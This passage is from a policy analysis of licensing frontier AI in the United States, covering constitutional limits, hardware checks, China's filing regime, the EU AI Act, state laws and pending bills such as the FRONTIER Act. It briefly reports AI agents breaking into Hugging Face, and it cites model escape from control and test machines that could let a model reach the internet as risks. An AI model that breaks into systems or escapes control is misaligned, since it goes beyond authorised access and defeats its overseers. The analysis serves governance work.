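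The burden of proof is the most serious conflict, because a licence normally puts it on the applicant. Mark and Scher accept that the government would have to justify a refusal, but they also want developers to make a safety case before development starts, and they don't explain how to reconcile the two. A compromise is possible, since the Court let states require exhibitors to submit every film in advance. Congress could require developers to hand over all their evidence before release, then make the regulator prove that the model is dangerous. But developers could then release a model whenever the tests were inconclusive, as they often are for AI.

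The government's duty to go to court may matter less. The Ninth Circuit noted that Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether it applies to every licence, and that some would excuse the government where applicants are likely to sue on their own. A developer that has spent $1bn on a model would have good reason to sue, unlike the exhibitor, for whom a single film might not be worth a long lawsuit.

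Prompt court review would be harder to achieve. The U.S. Supreme Court offered Maryland the example of a New York law on obscene books, which gave the judge two days to decide after a hearing. A judge can read a book in that time, but hearing evidence about whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen could take weeks.

How closely a court examines a refusal also depends on the regulator's reason. If the regulator refuses a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, the regulator is objecting to the content of what the model writes, so the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass that test. If the regulator objects that the model breaks into computers or that thieves could easily steal it, a court would probably apply an easier test. Courts have often let governments regulate software for what it does. One court upheld the indictment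 of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

Mark and Scher think a licence could pass even the harder test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training in law and conflict resolution, without requiring the government to prove that the groups planned an imminent attack. From this, Mark and Scher infer that courts would accept a limit aimed at biological weapons, though perhaps not one aimed at loss of control, which judges may find too abstract. But that ban covered help to particular groups, whereas a developer offers its model to everyone, and most users have lawful purposes.

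They also suggest that a licence that does not depend on content would not need the *Freedman* safeguards. Even so, Congress could not let officials refuse any model they thought contrary to the public interest. The Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier Supreme Court ruling that officials may not have boundless discretion over a licence to speak, even where a neutral ban would be lawful.

A condition that stopped developers from publishing their research would be even riskier. The government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A licence to operate a large data centre is much safer legally because, according to Mark and Scher, the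 First Amendment doesn't cover hardware.

### Could an agency act without Congress?

A president might want an existing agency to license models rather than wait for a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to reject a climate rule that pushed power companies away from coal. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to find the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court did not think this phrase covered restructuring the energy market. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

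Private investment in AI passed $100bn in 2024, so general licensing would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to impose it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can set only voluntary standards. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for defence, so using it to keep products off the market would invite a lawsuit.

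Their conclusion is convincing for a general licence. It is less certain for narrower controls, such as the order on Fable 5, because Congress has clearly given the Commerce Department power over exports.

An explicit statute would remove most of the doubt about the agency's authority, but the agency would still need time to write its rules. White House review of an important rule can take 90 days, public comment often takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. To ask ten or more companies the same questions, the agency needs separate approval for the form. Mark and Scher say getting that approval can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

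One proposal would have Congress exempt an AI regulator from White House review and public comment, which could save most of a year each time the regulator changed its tests. However, a court can still strike down a rule if the agency overlooked an important part of the problem, and outside experts often point out such omissions during the comment period.

### What hearing would a developer get?

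The government may not take someone's property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much process is enough by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra procedure would burden the government.

A developer that claims it was owed a hearing must first show that it was legally entitled to what the government took away or refused. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that a state university did not owe a hearing to a professor whose one-year contract it had not renewed, because he had hoped for another contract but was not entitled to one. A first-time applicant for an AI licence might be in the same position if the law left the decision to the regulator's judgement. The applicant would have a better argument if the law entitled every developer that met a published standard to a licence.

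Someone who already has a licence is better protected. Georgia used to suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. In 1971 the Supreme Court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be at fault. In an emergency the hearing can come later, as the Court decided in a 1908 case over officials' seizure of diseased food.

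Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a dangerous model the same way, because uncontrollable AI would be far worse than diseased food. They are probably right if the regulator has good evidence of an emergency. But they assume that the model is dangerous, which is what the hearing would have to decide.

They also suggest making licences expire, so that no developer gains a permanent entitlement. This would help the government in court but make it harder for developers to plan expensive projects. Congress could grant developers more protection than the Constitution requires, as it did when it gave drug companies the right to a hearing if their applications are refused.

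### Where a government can check for a licence

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, and few companies make it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it follows frontier AI rules.

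| Where to check | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | An unlicensed company equipping a large data centre | Chips already sold, smuggled or made outside the system |
| Large data centres | A secret training run at a known site | Sites in countries that refuse inspections, and runs spread over many small sites |
| Cloud providers | An unlicensed developer renting computers | Developers that own their computers or divide the work among providers |
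| The domestic market | A foreign company selling an unlicensed model | Free downloads, and attacks launched from abroad |

Inspectors could check a data centre without seeing what it computes. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

Cloud providers would have to report to a common authority, because a developer could split a training run among them. Larkfield, the invented developer, needed 100,000 chips for 12 weeks to perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If it rented 5,000 chips from each of 20 providers, each would see only about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26. Coordinating 20 sites would make training slower, but no provider would know that it was part of a frontier project.

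Better algorithms weaken all the checks on hardware. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as earlier sections assumed, then in two years Larkfield's model would need only about 11,000 chips. Belfield accepts that such improvements, or advances in training across many sites, would undermine his proposals. Hardware checks also do little to control a finished model, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it.

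A government has some influence over foreign developers that want customers in its country. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, report on a meeting of experts about a law that Britain was then planning. They hope for a "London Effect", in which British rules change what companies do elsewhere. A developer may find it cheaper to follow one country's rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model, though this works better for a market as large as America's. They also propose applying the law to any company whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain. That would give officials a legal basis to act, but it would not help much against a developer with no staff, sales or property there.

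A ban on downloading foreign weights would be the hardest rule to enforce. In the United States it would also raise the First Amendment issue again, because users would claim a right to receive the weights. The government could more easily forbid banks, hospitals and cloud companies from running unlicensed models. Most businesses would obey, but the rule wouldn't stop a criminal with his own computers. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering free safety evaluations to attract open-weight developers, which might work for those who want business customers.

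### Would development move abroad?

American developers would find it difficult to avoid a national licence by moving abroad. They would have to move their staff and obtain chips whose export the US government controls, and they would still need a licence to sell to American customers. Critics often warn that licensing would only move AI development elsewhere. That warning is more serious for a small country, because a developer could give up that country's market without losing much revenue.

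The bigger danger for the United States is that foreign developers catch up while American ones wait for permission. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is similar to AISI's estimate for hacking ability. Some Chinese developers may be even closer, since Moonshot AI largely matched Fable 5 within two months of its release.

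Larkfield's 19-week delay was slightly longer than a four-month lead, so foreign rivals could have an equivalent model on sale by the time Larkfield reached its first customers. Larkfield would keep some of its research lead, because it could use its model internally and start work on the next one. Some rivals would also be slower, because they train partly on leading models' answers and would have to wait for the release. But Larkfield would lose sales, and investors might give it less money for the next model.

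The best reply to the critics is that a licence can be useful without covering everyone. If a few American companies are the first to build models with dangerous abilities, a licence would govern those companies during the months before anyone else has an equivalent model. Those months would help more against hacking than against biological weapons, as with a delay on publishing weights. The benefit would disappear if a foreign developer took the lead, because the licence would then restrain only models that were already behind.

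### Agreements between countries

Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of regulating first. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would check whether each country properly regulates its frontier developers. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. He expects this to take years or decades.

The threat would work only on countries that cannot make good enough chips themselves. It would give China even more reason to build its own, and each success would weaken the agreement. The plan has also become politically harder. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, he could build on first steps that included Biden's executive order, but Trump has since revoked it.

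Countries could start by accepting each other's decisions. Caputo and colleagues want Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, while keeping the power to act directly in an emergency. Developers would then not have to repeat tests in every country. But each regulator would have to trust the others' work, and the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers suggests that even allies may lack that trust.

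The United States and China have agreed on much less. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Neither commits the two countries to license developers or admit inspectors. But if the two governments used the channel to share how their own models had failed, a licensing regulator in either country could test for those failures.

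## Which AI laws and bills come closest to a licence?

China makes companies get something close to a licence before they open a chatbot to the public. In the European Union and three American states, the law lets developers decide whether to release a model, though the European Commission can now restrict a model afterwards. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its members have proposed measures ranging from incident reports to a halt on advanced development.

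### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other bodies issued rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file it with the regulator. This requirement covers nearly every chatbot open to the Chinese public. The rules exempt companies that only do research or don't offer their services to the public in China.

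"Filing" sounds like registration, but officials test the model first and can refuse it on the merits, so in practice it works as permission.

The company first tests its own model against an official standard. The version published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The regulator's provincial office checks the results and runs its own tests, then passes the application to Beijing.

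By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. A product built on a model that has already completed it needs only a simpler registration with the province. The regulator publishes the names of successful services but not how many it refuses. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, and passed on the second attempt, after months.

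China has therefore shown that officials can process hundreds of applications when the standard is mostly about what a chatbot says, but not that they can judge catastrophic risk. A model that answered one in 20 of the questions it should refuse would pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for political jokes, but someone who wanted instructions for making a pathogen could keep asking until the model answered.

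### Europe: release first, restrict later

The EU's AI Act requires no licence for a general-purpose model, but a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training computation must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

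These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this instruction a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

Europe can therefore refuse a model only after the Commission has built a case, and customers can use the model in the meantime. A recall would come too late for an open-weight model. Most companies will assess their own compliance, even for uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

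### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earns more than $500m a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1m for a violation, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

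New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds a duty to register. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. California also passed two laws in 2026. SB 813 covers independent verifiers, which are private bodies that the government approves to audit developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. These state laws move gradually from disclosure towards inspection, but none requires an official's consent before release.

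Congress may replace much of this state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of a federal bill that would stop states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and put developers into tiers, with heavier duties for larger ones. The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The amounts are totals for the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

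| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of spending on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
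| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The registration clause is worded like a licence requirement, but it only requires registration. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement only gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the clause gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The penalty is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

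A developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. One that had spent $20bn on a dangerous model but earned almost nothing, perhaps because it used the model only internally, would not have to register, publish a framework or hire a verifier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. This limit protects small companies from the gradually increasing burden that critics of licensing fear, but it also leaves some capable models outside the rules.

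The bill does create a real licence, but for verifiers rather than AI developers. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. She would have to revoke the licence if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the verifier would keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

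Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A valuable model could pass this test with a chance of disaster so high that an aircraft or a reactor with the same odds would never get a licence. Suppose a model will bring $500bn of benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1,000bn. The expected harm is $100bn, so the model passes easily.

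### The power to suspend

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model escaping control. The risk that a model will help criminals defraud a million people separately would not qualify.

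A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made fresh ones. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10m a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

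The June order on Fable 5 included none of these protections. The bill would allow federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure, though a future administration might still give different reasons and use export law.

The power may also be wider than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", which apparently does not require the disaster itself to be near. A model that today creates a foreseeable chance of an attack next year might qualify, though a court could well read "imminent" more narrowly. Either way, the Secretary would have to show that a model was dangerous, so a model with inconclusive test results would stay on sale, whereas a licensing requirement would keep it off the market.

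### Supervising the firm instead of approving the model

Two arguments support stopping at this point. The first is that the law should regulate companies rather than their individual products. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a threshold. American regulators already oversee insurance and finance this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

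Their case against rules triggered by a model's training computation rests partly on the example of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, just after OpenAI began releasing models that improved by reasoning for longer before they answered. One of these, a small model called o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

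Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may restart a failed run, use one model to write training data for another, or let a model keep learning after release, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of this work counts. Suppose a covered model helps to invent a design that needs less computation, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers the successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they expect the answers to be complicated, differ between states and encourage evasion.

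Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief taking the company's algorithms, are not tied to any one model. Only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so a regulator could get to know all of them. Above all, Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce evidence about poorly understood risks, and officials who follow a company's work for years will see more than those who receive a file about each finished model.

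This is a strong argument against relying on compute thresholds but a much weaker one against licensing, because a government can license firms without using such thresholds. Banks, the most familiar example of firms under constant supervision, need a charter before they can open. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be, so licensing firms would fit their proposal.

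A trigger based on spending also fails if a small company develops a dangerous model cheaply. And even a good supervisor sometimes has to make a decision about a particular product. The same company, OpenAI, released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If its managers had wanted to sell the second model anyway, a supervisor with no power over releases could have argued with them but not stopped them, however well it knew the company.

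### Licensed private regulators

The other argument is that government should license private regulators to oversee AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made it in a 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and require every AI developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the best and cheapest ways to achieve those outcomes, and would lose their licences if they failed.

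Hadfield and Clark think that officials lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and replace an outdated test in weeks. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. The bill would license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods, so Congress would not have to write any one method into law.

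The proposal depends on the government being able to tell when a private regulator has failed. This is feasible when accidents are frequent. But years might pass without a catastrophe even if the regulator was useless, so the government would have to judge the regulator's work directly, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without.

#### Who pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own verifier. The bill bars a large developer's yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving pay that depends on its findings. It leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to be written later.

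A verifier must prove its independence from the AI industry, yet its customers would be a handful of the industry's largest companies, and those rules would have to resolve this conflict of interest. Suppose a verifier makes $6m a year in profit from one developer, which will go elsewhere after a harsh report. Suppose also that leniency carries a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs the verifier its licence, worth $100m. The expected loss from leniency is $2m a year, less than the $6m profit it protects. With the other figures unchanged, the verifier would have a financial reason to be strict only if the licence were worth more than $300m or the annual chance of losing it were above 6%.

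The threat of lawsuits would hardly change this calculation. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection like this, few firms would take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But it also means that a careless verifier would risk little besides losing its licence.

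An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that how auditors are paid can greatly affect what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors chosen and paid by factories often recorded emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Emissions are easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so false reports about AI would probably be harder to catch.

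The Under Secretary could copy part of this by having a second verifier repeat the first one's work, since the bill lets her order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings. Congress could copy the rest by making developers pay into a fund and letting the regulator choose which verifier assesses each developer.

#### What happens after a bad report

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has grown large enough to need a verifier, and the verifier finds that Larkfield's test machines could let a model reach the internet. The verifier sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time. Within 14 days, Larkfield must describe what it has done or plans to do about the problem. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the report, Larkfield must send the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publish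 the report with sensitive parts removed.

Larkfield may keep testing and releasing models throughout. It can meet the deadline for responding by saying that it disagrees and will change nothing. The bill sets fines of up to $1m a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports, but does not list ignoring the verifier's advice as an offence. The Under Secretary could close part of this gap, because the bill requires her to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

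Larkfield would face other pressures. Customers could read the criticism, and anyone the model later harmed could use it as evidence of negligence. If the verifier thought the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But for a serious weakness short of that, it is unclear whether anyone could hold back Larkfield's next model. If Larkfield needed a licence, it would have to wait until it had fixed the machines.

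### Other bills in Congress

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require less of developers before release than the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to remain able to shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents.

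Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that did not comply would be fined $100,000 or more for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so. This definition matches the danger better than a compute threshold, but a developer could not easily know beforehand whether its model was covered.

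Another Warner bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the government 45 days' access to a model. A Republican objection blocked it in the Senate, Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. This access alone wouldn't amount to a licence, because officials could examine a model but not block it. Adding a power to suspend would bring it close to one. Officials would then have weeks to examine each model and could stop it before it reached the public, though they would still have to prove their case.

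Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) discussed a draft bill that would explicitly let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. It would also make developers design their models to prevent catastrophes. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would test the models.

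Warner, who was still reviewing the draft in mid-September, complained in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. Both accounts can be right if the power to block was narrow or still under discussion. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, Cruz and Klobuchar said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

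The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is stricter than a licence, at least at first. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. If the regulator then required a favourable review before developers could proceed, a licensing system would replace the pause.

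Much would also depend on what counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secure computer systems without permission. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the bill might ban some existing models. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face in July.

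### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a much less demanding accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

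It resembles the executive order of 2 June in this respect. Trump softened that order before signing it, cutting the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December.

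The Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over at least four Republicans there. Trump could then veto it. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". If every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Lawmakers are trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto, and might try to do the same with AI safety measures.

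Disclosure and audit requirements have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. The FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to stop a model, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models able to improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, and would punish employees who deploy "unauthorized systems", which implies that someone would have the power to authorise systems. But in early December AP found no consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

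Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits of how far developers use AI to build new AI, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could then go further than Congress, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more of them. A state could apparently license frontier developers itself.
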